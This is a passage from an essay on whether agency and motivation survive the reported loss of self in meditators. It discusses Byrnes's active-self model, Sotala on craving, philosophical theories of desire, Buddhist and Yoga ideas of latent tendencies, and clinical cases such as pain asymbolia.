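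More recent studies have looked for changes in how people register their own actions, without asking whether they feel in control. In *Modulation of sensory attenuation by intensive meditation practice* (Poublan-couzardot, Foncelle and colleagues, 2026), a lever pressed on a participant's finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force by pressing with the other hand. People usually press too hard, which suggests that the brain dampens sensations it expects from its own movements. The same dampening makes it hard to tickle yourself. Some researchers think that weaker dampening in schizophrenia leads patients to misjudge which actions are their own.

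The study tested 42 experienced meditators. Nineteen were tested before, during and after a ten-day retreat with about seven hours of meditation a day, and the other 23 were tested at similar intervals while they waited for their retreat. Before the retreat, people who scored higher on mindfulness questionnaires tended to show less dampening, as Poublan-Couzardot and colleagues had predicted. But the retreat did not reduce dampening overall. With only 19 people tested on retreat, the study could have missed a small effect, and the researchers did not select people who had lost their sense of agency.

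Clinicians told some of Martin's participants that their descriptions resembled depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* used a task based on the finding that people tend to judge an action and its result as closer together in time when they acted intentionally. People who reported many depersonalisation experiences did not differ significantly from people who reported few, either on this task or in how much agency they said they felt overall. The task may be a poor measure of agency. Lush and Dienes note that simply believing one event caused the other can shorten the apparent interval as much as acting intentionally does, provided people have similar information in both cases.

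Lush and Dienes also compare meditation with hypnosis. On the theory they favour, a hypnotised person whose arm rises "by itself" is raising it intentionally but is unaware of the intention. They suggest that experienced meditators, by contrast, are unusually aware of their intentions, and they cite evidence that meditators are harder to hypnotise. This makes it puzzling that people at Location 4 report that their actions simply happen. They may notice their intentions as they form but no longer attribute them to anyone, or, like hypnotised people, they may fail to notice them. Libet's task could help to decide which. If people at Location 4 place the urge to move as early as other meditators do, they are probably aware of it. If they place it unusually late, as the theory predicts for easily hypnotised people, their sense that actions simply happen may come from missing the intentions behind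 them.

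## Why action continues when the active self disappears

Some of Martin's participants said they couldn't make decisions, yet they went on studying, teaching and advising institutions. Steven Byrnes thinks this seems paradoxical only because most people are mistaken about what produces their actions. In *[Intuitive self-models] 6. Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, he proposes that awakening removes the active self from a person's self-model, but the brain processes that people credit to the active self keep running.

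Byrnes offers this explanation with low confidence. He says he has meditated for several hours in total and stopped in 2007. He relies mainly on Martin's study, which he treats as a collection of anecdotes, and on books by meditation teachers.

### How a brain comes to picture an active self

Byrnes starts from the idea that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is always learning to predict what will happen next. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self* he compares three things it might have to predict. A rock in the hand soon becomes predictable. Nobody can predict each speck of television static, but the specks don't matter, so people stop paying attention to them. A live mouse holds people's attention and stays hard to predict however long they watch it, so the most they can learn is to expect surprises.

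People then treat the surprise as a property of the mouse, much as they call a film scary when the fear is their own. Someone baffled by a complicated clock can attribute her surprise to not knowing how the gears fit together, but the unpredictability of a mouse or another person seems to belong to the creature itself. Byrnes calls this apparent property "vitalistic force". The concept of wanting that people apply to the coffee drinker builds on it.

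A small child who applies these concepts to her own mind finds the same pattern. The thought of a biscuit attracts her, and she can't predict which plan for getting one she will think of, only that it will probably end with a biscuit. Her self-model therefore comes to include someone inside her who wants the biscuit.

The active self seems unpredictable by nature, so the concept leaves no room for prior causes. Byrnes thinks this is why people feel that explanations of their choices threaten their free will. "You wanted lunch because your stomach was empty" feels like a slight threat, and a complete account of the neurons involved seems to leave no choice at all. He considers this a mistake. If physical laws determine a decision, they do so through the person's weighing of her options, so the weighing still matters. But people are slow to give up the concept of an active self because they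 have made good predictions with it all their lives.

This is a hypothesis about child development, and Byrnes's main point could hold even if the details are wrong. It requires only that the active self is a learned concept that a brain can work without. As a sign that self-models vary, he quotes a self-described anthropologist on Reddit, who writes that the Haitian Vodou practitioners they work with find hearing from a spirit as ordinary as hearing the phone ring. This is weak evidence, but the variety of Martin's reports also suggests that self-models vary.

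### What awakening takes away

In *Mastering the Core Teachings of the Buddha*, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram advises people to notice that sensations, including intentions to act, arise on their own. Byrnes suggests that each time a meditator notices an intention arising this way, similar intentions may become a little less likely to seem like the active self's doing, until the active self appears to do nothing and the concept falls out of use. He thinks the concept probably remains stored in the brain, even after decades, without affecting experience or behaviour.

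His account also explains why teachers warn against trying too hard. People picture the active self as the one making an effort, so trying hard to get rid of that self brings it to mind.

One reader correctly objected that nobody sees brain processes while meditating. A meditator can observe that a thought arrived without her noticing anyone produce it, but this doesn't show her that neurons produced it or that it had no author. Byrnes's claim that the active self corresponds to nothing in the brain therefore has to rest on his wider argument about how brains work. He thinks awakened people's self-models are more accurate than most on this one point but often wrong elsewhere, for example when a teacher reports an invisible source of all life.

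To explain why reports of lost agency sound so alarming, Byrnes imagines travelling back in time to tell Julius Caesar that Jupiter doesn't make lightning. In Caesar's model of the world, all lightning comes from Jupiter, so he would think the visitor was denying that lightning exists. The visitor means only that it has another cause.

The executive may mean that deciding and acting still happen, but that he no longer finds anyone inside who causes them. Most people would misunderstand him because they assume that a strong-willed active self produces energetic action and a feeble one produces occasional, half-hearted action. They would therefore expect a person without an active self to be in a stupor.

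The lightning analogy shows why the loss of a sense of agency doesn't imply the loss of purposeful action, but it can't show that the action stays the same. Lightning doesn't depend on what Caesar believes about Jupiter, whereas a self-model is part of the brain that produces the behaviour, so changing it might change the behaviour too. Byrnes accepts that the self-model has some effect, through the associations between thoughts.

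### Motivation without anyone who wants

In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes offers an explanation of action that doesn't rely on an active self. Thoughts arise for reasons that include innate drives, past learning and whatever the person was thinking a moment before. People keep the thoughts with positive valence, which attract them, and drop the ones that repel them. The thoughts they keep prompt planning, and a good enough plan leads to action.

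Byrnes rewrites ordinary statements to remove the active self. "I want to go to the zoo" becomes "the idea of going to the zoo is attractive", and "I had the idea of closing the window" becomes "the idea of closing the window came up". One reader replied that "I" is useful in such sentences because it identifies whose brain the speaker is talking about. Byrnes doesn't dispute this, since he is describing what happens in the brain and isn't advising anyone on how to talk.

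Byrnes calls a thought self-reflective when it is about the person having it. A student doing algebra has a self-reflective thought if she thinks "I'm useless at this", but not if she thinks "now solve for *x*", which is about the problem. Self-reflective thoughts matter a great deal in his favourite kind of example, in which a man wants to get out of bed and doesn't.

In everyday terms, the man has a train to catch and wants to get up, but the pillow is so soft that he can't. He thinks of the desire to get up as his own and of the comfort as something holding him back. He might promise himself a caffè mocha at the station if he gets there early, or he might get up by force of will.

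Byrnes describes the same morning as a contest between two attractive thoughts. One is the man's self-reflective thought of being up and on his way. The other is about how the pillow feels and doesn't include him. Both thoughts belong to the same brain and prompt planning. The first leads to the promise of a mocha, and the second to reasons why five more minutes would do no harm.

The man regards only the desire to get up as his own. He likes to think of himself as getting up, not as lying there while the train leaves, so the desire to stay in bed seems to come from outside him. A smoker may disown a craving for the same reason. The man's self-model includes both desires but wrongly represents the desire to stay in bed as not his.

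The desire to get up has a slight advantage over the desire to stay in bed, because elaborate plans usually involve managing one's own mind. The man can use what he knows about himself more easily to get up than to stay in bed, since thinking about himself makes getting up more appealing. Byrnes gives the parallel case of a smoker trying to quit. She could drive to a friend's house, where the smell of smoke and an open packet would overcome her resolve. But spelling out this plan makes her think of herself as someone who breaks her resolutions, and the plan loses its appeal. A quick plan to get a cigarette can still succeed if she carries it out before any such thought arises.

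Willpower, in Byrnes's account, is the simplest plan of this kind. The man keeps his attention on the thought of himself getting up, so that the feeling of the pillow can't displace it. This often fails. Byrnes's hypothesis is that deliberately directing one's attention is innately unpleasant, because it keeps the brain from doing anything else. If the man concentrates too hard, the whole plan becomes unattractive and he drops it, but if he concentrates too little, the feeling of the pillow takes over his attention.

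Suppose the man has lost his active self. The thought of being up can still arise and attract him, and so can the feel of the pillow. If he gets up, he may report that it just happened. Byrnes explains that action continues because the contest between these thoughts does not require a self that owns them.

Byrnes's account seems to imply that people who have lost the active self should be worse at getting out of bed by force of will and at long projects, though he doesn't discuss this. He says that willpower and the most sophisticated planning depend on self-reflective thoughts. He also says that awakened people have fewer of these thoughts, and that the ones they have are less closely tied to anything strongly attractive or repellent. But he points out that Ingram wrote a 600-page book in this state, and Martin's doctoral student reported no agency at all.

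Most of Martin's participants said that thoughts about themselves had become much rarer but hadn't stopped, and a few such thoughts may be enough for action to continue. The people who reported none are harder to explain. They may have had some without noticing, or complex planning may need less self-reflection than Byrnes believes. They may also have kept thinking about their own minds, as any planner must, but no longer counted those thoughts as being about a self.

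### A broken loop in anxiety

Byrnes does expect awakening to change some feelings, and anxiety is his main example. Suppose a woman gets an email from a friend who has health news and wants to talk. The woman's brainstem produces an anxious reaction, with physical arousal and a strong pull on her attention. Her thoughts turn to what might explain the feeling, and she imagines that her friend is seriously ill. That thought makes her expect more anxiety, and in Byrnes's account, the expectation helps cause the reaction. If she then learns that her friend is fine, the feeling leads her to think of the good news instead and gradually subsides.

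Another loop can form without the friend. The woman notices that she is anxious. In an ordinary self-model, the one who notices is the active self, which is closely associated with the body and its feelings. So the thought "I am anxious" leads back to the tight chest and racing heart. She expects more of the same and becomes anxious about being anxious.

Byrnes thinks that losing the active self breaks this second loop. The woman can still notice the feeling, but noticing no longer has a special connection with her body, so it doesn't feed back into the feeling. In his terms, the active self had been a bridge between awareness and everything else that people think of as theirs. The connection was strong because the concept of the active self involves surprise, which is hard to ignore. Whatever replaces it in the self-model seems more like ordinary machinery, which can go unnoticed.

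Suppose, using invented numbers, that anxiety starts at 100 and would halve every minute if left alone, but noticing it adds back 40% of the previous minute's level. Anxiety then falls by only 10% each minute and is still about 59 after five minutes. Without the loop, it would be about 3. Breaking the loop shortens the episode but doesn't make its first moments milder, because anxiety starts at 100 either way. Worry about the friend's illness could also keep the anxiety going by itself, which is why Byrnes expects a direct fall only in anxiety about anxiety, and an indirect fall in the rest.

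He doesn't assume that this would be an improvement. People can dismiss a repellent idea, such as shredding their savings, but pain and anxiety also hold their attention, which stops them from ignoring a problem to think about something nicer. Someone who feels no anxiety about a worrying symptom may never get round to seeing a doctor. The bereaved doctor whom Martin visited hadn't noticed changes in his sleep and appetite that his girlfriend could list. His case fits Byrnes's account if the bodily reaction continued after it stopped holding his attention, but fits less well if breaking the loop was supposed to calm the body too.

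Byrnes also uses the scarcity of self-reflective thoughts to explain Martin's findings about memory. People often recall events by asking themselves questions such as "What was I doing this morning?" Someone who rarely has such thoughts may conclude that her memories are gone, even though seeing a friend would bring back yesterday's conversation. She will also miss appointments, because people usually remember them when they think about how their day is going. Byrnes adds that some of the memory loss may be real, since people whose minds wander less into the past rehearse it less.

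In a note dated November 2026, Byrnes wrote that he now thought the second half of the post on awakening was "kinda wrong" and that a new version was on its way. He didn't say which claims he meant. The removal of the active self and the Caesar analogy come early in the post, but the accounts of anxiety and memory come late, so it is best to treat the later accounts as provisional.

### What practitioners dispute

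A commenter who reports having experienced the loss of self thinks Byrnes has misunderstood equanimity. Breaking a loop could shorten an unpleasant feeling, but the commenter says equanimity makes the feeling less unpleasant while it lasts, without weakening it. A person could become good at either one without the other.

The commenter raises cases that Byrnes's explanation does not easily fit. Equanimity is easier to apply to physical pain than to anxiety, although the explanation mainly concerns anxiety. Equanimity also improves pleasant sensations, such as hearing music one loves, and works even on white noise or the blackness behind closed eyes. A loop that sustains distress has no obvious role in any of these. Another reader claimed to have suddenly gained the ability to apply equanimity to pain without meditating, which suggests that equanimity may not depend on losing the active self.

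Byrnes replied that he and the commenter were using "equanimity" differently. He meant a person's general evenness of mood, while the commenter seemed to mean a learned way of directing attention that might contribute to it. He also distinguished an emotion's presence in the body from its hold on the person's attention. He expects that expert meditators can quickly loosen that hold but can't switch off the bodily reaction. The commenter agreed with the distinction but maintained that equanimity seems to change the sensation itself.

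This is one person's report about private experience, which nobody else can easily check. But if it is right, it matters more to Byrnes's theory than he acknowledged. In that theory, valence is what makes people act. If equanimity makes pain less repellent without making it less intense, it should also weaken the motive to escape the pain, which would mean that meditation changes motives directly.

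A Zen practitioner who reports living in PNSE found no major errors in the post but objected to the idea that the active self lies dormant. Many of a person's beliefs and habits formed while the active self was present, and they still presuppose it after it has vanished from experience. Replacing them takes further work, which few people finish.

A more mundane explanation is that action continues out of habit. After an awakening, a professor might go on defending her reputation for years because she learned to do it when there still seemed to be a self to defend. Habits can outlast the beliefs that produced them, so observers who saw no change soon afterwards would learn little about whether her motives depend on an active self. They would need to see whether the habit weakened over the next ten years, especially once defending her reputation stopped bringing her any reward.

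A commenter who draws on Tibetan Buddhism makes a different complaint, that Byrnes has mistaken a stage for the goal. In Byrnes's account, awareness ends up watching the body and its feelings as a detached witness. The commenter objects that this still divides the witness from what it watches. On his view, the path is a general loosening of assumptions, which continues past witnessing until the meditator sees that the model without a self is as much a construction as the model with one.

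*Meditation insights as phase shifts in your self-model*, a reply to Byrnes, accepts his basic framework and argues that meditation also changes where people draw the boundary between themselves and the world. A passage that Byrnes himself quotes from the teacher Adyashanti supports this. It compares awakening to looking in a mirror and thinking "that's me", except that one has the thought about everything one meets.

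Neither point affects the explanation of why action continues, which requires only that the active self is gone, but both matter to whose interests people act for. A man who comes to experience a stranger as himself may well have a new reason to care about the stranger's toothache, while merely ceasing to picture an inner decider gives him no obvious one. Others could observe whether people who report such an experience behave more generously, and Byrnes doubts that they do. His working assumption is that people in PNSE are about as kind or unkind as everyone else.

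### Sotala on craving

In his blog post *From self to craving* (2020), the writer Kaj Sotala gives a reason to expect a broader change in motivation. He builds on the Buddhist idea that craving depends on a sense of self. Craving here means wanting something and also feeling that things need to be different from how they are. Sotala regards craving as one motivational system among several, so a person can lose much of it and still have plenty of reasons to act.

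A woman with a headache may reach for a painkiller because the pain is unpleasant and the tablets are in the drawer. If she also craves relief, she feels that she can't be all right until the pain stops, and she struggles against it while she waits for the tablet to work. This need refers to her, because she is the one who must not be in pain. On Sotala's view, the need weakens as her sense of self weakens, but she would still take the painkiller because the pain would still be unpleasant.

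Some goals don't depend on the self. Someone absorbed in fitting shelves into an alcove is thinking about the shelves, and it doesn't matter who solves the problem. But someone who is sad and wants to be happy can't state her goal without referring to herself. Sotala's theory suggests that awakening should leave the first kind of goal largely intact and weaken the second.

Byrnes and Sotala both expect people to keep acting after the sense of self fades, and to be less distressed about being distressed. They disagree about how much of ordinary motivation depends on the self. Byrnes thinks people mistakenly credit the active self with work that other processes were doing all along, while Sotala thinks the sense of self was helping to drive one of those processes.

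### Removing or revising self-related processing

Both views leave it unclear what has gone when someone reports having no self. The philosopher Bronwyn Finnigan (2025) asks whether "no-self" means removing self-related processing or revising it. Such processing includes anything a mind does to identify information as being about itself, from locating its body to worrying about its reputation.

It is hard to believe that Martin's participants had lost their self-models completely. They put up lists to remind themselves of appointments, which would have been useless unless they could tell their own appointments from other people's. They also answered to their names and recounted their own pasts. Some processing in each of them must still have kept track of one particular person, whatever they experienced.

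A revision of the self-model can be small or large. After a small one, a person might still track her body, plans and social standing but no longer represent an owner of these things. Byrnes describes roughly this, since he removes one concept and keeps most of the rest. A larger revision might also change how much the tracked information matters, so that an insult to this particular person is still recognised as an insult but no longer seems to need a response. Sotala's theory requires the self-model to change in this larger way, but doesn't require it to be removed.

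The distinction also makes "I have no self" a poor guide to motives. Two people could both say it sincerely when one has only stopped picturing an inner decider and the other has also stopped needing to be admired. They might still behave differently at a prize-giving.

### Observations that would favour one view

Both men expect awakened people to keep their jobs, so a steady career doesn't favour either view, and neither does reduced anxiety. The best evidence would come from desires that involve little thought about oneself, such as the desire to sleep.

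Byrnes's account implies that the pillow should be as tempting as ever after spiritual awakening, because its appeal never depended on the active self. If anything, the man should find it harder to get up, because fewer thoughts of himself as a punctual person would help him do it. Sotala's account implies that getting up should often be easier, because the man no longer feels that the comfort must not end. These are inferences from their theories, and neither writer has made the prediction in this form.

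Researchers could test this by recording people's choices before and after a long course of meditation. They might measure how much people pay for a few more minutes of warmth, or to avoid a brief, painful heat on the arm, and ask them separately how intense the heat is. If the ratings stay the same but people pay much less to avoid the heat, that would favour Sotala's view and support the commenter's claim about equanimity. If quick choices like these stay the same, and people change only in decisions where they stop to think about themselves, that would favour Byrnes's view.

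To test whether losing the active self changes behaviour, researchers would need to compare people who have lost it with people who have meditated just as much but haven't. Byrnes points out that awakening usually comes with an enormous amount of meditation, which might change people in other ways. He also suggests looking for evidence beyond self-reports, such as whether third parties say that awakened people get angry less often. Partners and colleagues would judge this better if they didn't know who had reported an awakening.

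Admiration would make another good test. Byrnes claims that people who identify with a universal consciousness still like to be admired, and want the admiration for their ordinary selves. If so, at least one strongly self-related motive survives. But Sotala could reply that a person can enjoy admiration without craving it. An observer would learn more by watching what such people do when they don't get the praise they expect.

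## Motives that remain without directing action

Martin interviewed a man at Location 4. They were on a college campus, where many young women were sunbathing on the lawns. Martin knew that the man was heterosexual and asked how he experienced the women. The man said that his eyes occasionally turned to one of them, but "nothing further would arise". He guessed that this was a low-level reproductive response wired into his nervous system.

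If his guess was right, part of his sexual desire was still active but didn't produce thoughts or feelings or lead him to approach anyone. Alternatively, he may have lost the desire, and his eyes may have turned as anyone's do when something moves. Which description is correct depends partly on facts about him and partly on what counts as wanting something.

### Reactions that go no further

Other participants said PNSE had not removed their reactions to old emotional triggers, such as painful family situations. Many of these reactions died out after two weeks to seven years, but some had lasted for decades. Even people at Location 4 had them, generally as a faint, vague sensation in the body.

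Long-time meditators at Location 2 said they could distinguish the first shift of attention from the bodily, mental and emotional reactions that followed it. An event might set off some of these and not others. At Locations 1 and 2, the whole sequence could still occur. When another driver dangerously cut them off, men might swear and make a rude gesture, but they were calm again within 2 to 90 seconds.

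Martin also describes how participants first controlled such reactions deliberately, then automatically, and later had fewer of them. A driver who holds back an insult still has a motive to insult. Once he holds back automatically, he may still have that motive but notice neither it nor the restraint. If he later reports that nothing arises, his report doesn't show whether the motive has gone or the restraint now works too early for him to notice anything.

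### What it takes to want something

Most philosophers since David Hume have assumed that desires are essentially states that motivate people, as Lauria and Deonna note in *The Nature of Desire* (2017). In Michael Smith's version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none at home and isn't willing to go to the shop. She still wants one, because she would get one if it were more convenient. Smith's reference to belief excludes tics such as stuttering, since a woman who stutters doesn't do it because she believes it will get her anything.

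On Smith's theory, a state that doesn't dispose anyone to act isn't a desire, but something can still keep a desire from producing action. Philosophers call this kind of obstacle a mask. For example, a glass packed in foam would survive a fall but is still fragile, because the foam interrupts the process that would break the glass without changing the glass itself. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn says he remains disposed to make coffee when he wakes in the morning, even on days when he sleeps past noon.

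Some obstacles remove the disposition itself. A sorcerer might watch over an unpacked glass, ready to harden it the moment anything strikes it. Philosophers call him a fink, and they find it harder to say whether the glass is fragile while he waits. Similarly, a man might have trained himself so that his desire for a drink disappears whenever he reaches for one. He would then want a drink at all times except when the desire could affect what he does.

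The philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks a desire could exist without causing action. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that depends on the brain's dopamine system. Roughly, when things turn out better than expected, the system strengthens whatever led up to them. Desires usually cause action and pleasure too, but Schroeder regards both as effects of a desire rather than parts of it.

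Suppose there are two paths across the campus, and only one passes the sunbathers. In a simple model of learning, each walk past them closes a fifth of the gap between the reward the man expects and the reward he gets. If the sight of the women still counts as a reward of 10 and he expects nothing at first, his expectation rises to 2 after one walk, 3.6 after two and about 4.9 after three. If the sight no longer counts as a reward, his expectation stays at 0. He might feel nothing in either case. But if he gradually came to prefer the path past the sunbathers, and nothing else explained the preference, then on Schroeder's theory he would probably still have the desire. Smith could agree, since the man would by then be disposed to act. The two would disagree only if the man kept learning but could never use what he learned.

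Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure, and T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in directed attention. The theories have different implications for the man and for the imaginary creatures Strawson calls Weather Watchers.

| | What wanting something involves | The man on campus | The Weather Watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | A disposition to do what one believes will bring it about | Has the desire only if something is blocking it | No desires |
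| Strawson | A disposition to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it doesn't | No desire if the sight neither pleased nor bothered him | Desires |
| Scanlon | The thought of it keeps returning in a favourable light | Probably no desire, since no thought followed | Desires, if thoughts of sunshine keep returning |
| Schroeder | Representations of it drive reward-based learning | Has the desire if the sight still acts as a reward | Desires, if they learn in this way |

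Schroeder's theory has the awkward consequence that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. Strawson's is hard to reconcile with the common view that pleasure comes from getting what one wants, since a cause can't be the same thing as its effect. Holistic theories count someone as wanting a thing if they show enough of the usual signs, rather than defining desire by a single feature. The man on campus showed only one very slight sign, so a holistic theory would probably not credit him with the desire on this evidence.

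### The Weather Watchers

Strawson introduced the Weather Watchers in *Mental Reality* (1994). According to the passage quoted in Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), they are intelligent creatures who live rooted to the surface of a planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but they lack the physiology for any behaviour and are "not even disposed to behave in any way".

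After a week of drizzle, a Weather Watcher might hope for sun, be pleased when the clouds thin and disappointed when they close again. It seems natural to say that the Weather Watcher wants the sun to come out. If it does, wanting doesn't require a disposition to act.

One reply is that the creature does have a disposition to act, because it would act if it had a suitable body. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, defends Strawson against this reply. He accepts that paralysed people keep their dispositions to act, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating. But paralysed people are still agents, and he agrees with Strawson that something cannot have a disposition to act if it would first have to be turned into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals in his own body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*, because it would do so if someone first assembled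 it into him.

This rule clearly excludes the heap of chemicals, but less clearly excludes the Weather Watchers, who already think and hope and might differ from a person paralysed since birth only in lacking muscles. Strawson has to stipulate that they also lack whatever in a human brain prepares movements. The more he takes away from them, the less we can judge from human experience whether their hopes count as desires.

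Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers want anything. On their account, a person wants an outcome only if she hasn't dismissed every kind of action as useless for bringing it about. They infer that nobody can want what she believes is already so, because she would have nothing left to do. Lauria and Deonna call this the "death of desire" principle and list it among the dogmas they think philosophers should re-examine.

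The blogger Atheist Ethicist objects that desires would then keep vanishing and reappearing. He borrows an example from Graham Forbes, in which a woman who wants God to exist is at first unsure whether God exists, then convinced that God does, and finally convinced that God doesn't. It is simpler to suppose that she wanted the same thing throughout than that her desire disappeared while she believed. Similarly, a magnetic field doesn't cease to exist when the compass detecting it breaks. But the blogger thinks we would never have reason to attribute desires to Weather Watchers, since we use desires to explain what agents do.

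Milligan looks for similar desires in ordinary people. In one example, a man's close friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants the substance to be water because he wants his friend to be right. He can't do anything to make it so, but his desire is more than an idle fancy because he cares about his friend. An opponent could call it a wish, or say that the man would act if he believed he could help. The bereaved also can't bring back the dead, but their longing tends to dispose them to do other things, and Milligan doesn't use them as an example.

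Strawson's case concerns outward behaviour, so even if it succeeds, a Weather Watcher's desire may still affect its mind. The creature dwells on the thought of sunshine and is disappointed by clouds. None of the theories in the table allows for a motive that has no effect under any conditions, and even Schroeder's requires some learning. It is therefore more useful to ask what the remaining motives of Martin's participants can still affect.

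### Desires that a person does not identify with

People can also disown a desire they still have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this in 1971 by distinguishing first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to prevail, but he takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same craving and is glad to have it.

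Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. If he got his wish, he would have a real craving that he welcomed but didn't act on. So whether a person identifies with a desire doesn't determine whether it moves him to act. A participant in PNSE who says "the anger isn't mine" may be reporting only that he no longer identifies with it.

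The comparison with a packed glass is less straightforward here because the restraint on the doctor's craving would come from inside him. If a glass survives a fall because of its own structure, we call it tough, rather than saying that something is masking its fragility. Cohen and Handfield raise a related problem for Smith in *Finking Frankfurt*. Smith has argued that people in some of Frankfurt's other examples keep the ability to act differently because an implanted device only masks or finks it. Cohen and Handfield think this explanation fails for the willing addict because his addiction belongs to him.

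Internal obstacles must sometimes leave a desire in place, though, or people could hardly have conflicting desires. A man who gets up to catch a train but still wants to stay in bed has both desires. If he learns that the train isn't running, he lies down again at once, without having to acquire a new desire. This suggests that a motive is blocked if removing the obstacle would be enough for it to direct action, and absent if the person would first have to acquire it.

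### Latent tendencies in Buddhist and Yoga texts

Buddhist writers discussed dormant motives long before modern philosophers did. They use the word *anusaya*, or latent tendency, for a disposition that persists without showing in thought or conduct. In *Majjhima Nikaya* 64, a discourse in the Pali canon, the Buddha asks his monks about five "fetters" that bind people to rebirth. A monk named Malunkyaputta lists them as identity view (the belief that some part of oneself is a lasting self), doubt, attachment to rules and rituals, sensual desire and ill will.

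The Buddha replies that followers of other sects could refute him by pointing to a baby. In Bhikkhu Ñāṇamoli and Bhikkhu Bodhi's translation, the Buddha says that a young infant doesn't even have the notion of identity, so it can't hold a view about identity, yet the underlying tendency to identity view lies within the infant. If the fetters existed only when they were active, every infant would be free of them.

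The infant's tendency hasn't shown itself because it hasn't had the chance, not because anything is restraining it. But the example may lead us to count too much as latent. A baby will learn Portuguese if the people around it speak Portuguese, yet few would say that it already has a tendency towards Portuguese in particular. The claim that an infant has a latent tendency towards identity view is plausible only if children develop that view almost whatever anyone teaches them, much as they grow teeth.

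The Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, writing around the fourth or fifth century, reports a view on which a passion is latent while asleep and active once awake. The sleeping passion is a power in the person to produce the active one, as a seed has the power to produce a plant. This resembles the modern distinction between standing and occurrent desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that standing desires are real desires and call them dispositions to generate desires. Others reply that standing desires explain too much to be only dispositions of that kind. For instance, a woman notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she had a standing desire to know what tea is available to her.

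In *Samyutta Nikaya* 22.89, a sick monk named Khemaka tells some elders that he doesn't regard anything in his body or mind as a self. They conclude that he must be fully awakened, but he says he isn't, because he still has the sense "I am", although he can't identify it with any one thing. He compares it to the scent of a lotus, which belongs to the whole flower and not to the petals or the stalk. He also compares it to the faint smell of cleaning agent that stays in a freshly washed cloth until its owner stores it in a perfumed box.

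The text lists a lingering desire and conceit "I am", so Khemaka's motives have changed less than his explicit view of himself. But he knows that these remain and corrects the elders, so his self-model is accurate on this point. The elders had wrongly inferred from his sincere beliefs that nothing else remained.

*Udana* 3.6 describes the reverse case. A monk named Pilindavaccha keeps calling other monks by an insulting word for outcastes, and they complain. The Buddha explains that Pilindavaccha feels no hatred but speaks this way from long habit, having been born a brahmin, a member of the priestly caste, for 500 lives in a row. This explanation relies on rebirth, but similar cases are common in ordinary life, such as a retired sergeant who shouts at his grandchildren without being angry. An observer who inferred contempt from the insult would attribute to Pilindavaccha a motive he no longer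 had.

A commentary on the *Yoga Sutra*, traditionally attributed to Vyasa, adds a distinction that the case of the infant lacks. It describes four states that five afflictions, including attachment and aversion, can be in: dormant, weakened, interrupted and active. An affliction is interrupted when another temporarily displaces it. In the commentary's example, a man named Chaitra is in love with one woman. He is still interested in other women, and that interest may become active later.

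A dormant affliction is like a seed that sprouts when the person meets its object. In someone who has gained the right kind of insight, the seed has been burnt and won't sprout even when the object is present. Until the object appears, a person with a dormant affliction may look and feel exactly like someone whose affliction has been destroyed. A monk who avoids everyone he used to desire therefore can't tell from his calm whether his desire is gone or only dormant. The same is true of Martin's participants who protected their inner peace by leaving situations that disturbed it.

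### Two clinical cases

Brain damage can separate parts of motivation that usually occur together. In auto-activation deficit, which the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described in the 1980s, patients may sit for hours without acting or speaking. The cause is usually damage in both hemispheres to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start actions. Patients often say their mind is blank when asked what they are thinking about. Yet they can hold a conversation or solve a difficult problem when someone prompts them, and they become inert again when the prompting stops.

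Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested 13 such patients in 2008 and compared them with 13 people who had Parkinson's disease. The patients could adjust their force on a handgrip when told how hard to squeeze. But when a harder squeeze would win money, they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones, unlike the people with Parkinson's. Their sweating still changed with the sum at stake, about as much as it did in the comparison group. Apparently their brains still registered that some sums were worth more, but this no longer affected how hard they squeezed.

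This is some of the best evidence that part of a motive can survive without directing action. It is harder to say whether the patients still *wanted* the money. Following an instruction doesn't show that they did, because the instruction may supply a new motive instead of activating an old one. It would help to know what a patient chooses to eat when someone prompts him to choose but doesn't suggest a dish. If he takes the dish he always loved, his preference has survived, but he can't start acting on it without a prompt.

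Strawson suggested that some people with brain injuries might be real examples of creatures with desires but no dispositions to act, like his imagined Weather Watchers. Patients with auto-activation deficit don't fit this description well, because they act when prompted and many report an empty mind, whereas the Weather Watchers have many hopes about the weather.

People with pain asymbolia, by contrast, act normally in most respects but are indifferent to pain. If a doctor pricks or burns them, they can say where it hurts and how much. But they don't pull away, and some smile or offer the doctor their other hand. Their brain damage often includes the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Prompting doesn't restore the missing concern. A patient might move his hand if the doctor told him to, but he would be doing it to obey the doctor rather than to escape the pain.

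Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek argued that they have the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Colin Klein thinks that their pain is normal but no longer motivates them because they have stopped caring about their bodies. On either view, they still feel a sensation but lack the motive to avoid pain that ordinarily accompanies it. Sotala thinks awakening weakens the craving for relief, but his meditator would still take a painkiller, so these patients have lost more than that craving.

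The faint sensations that Martin's participants felt in response to old triggers could resemble either condition. A tight stomach at the sight of an ex-wife might be a trace of resentment that no longer affects what the person does, just as the value of the money no longer affected the patients' grip. Or the resentment might be gone and only the sensation left. Both conditions are rare and follow serious brain damage, so although they show that such separations are possible, they provide little evidence about how often meditation produces them.

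### Telling a blocked motive from an absent one

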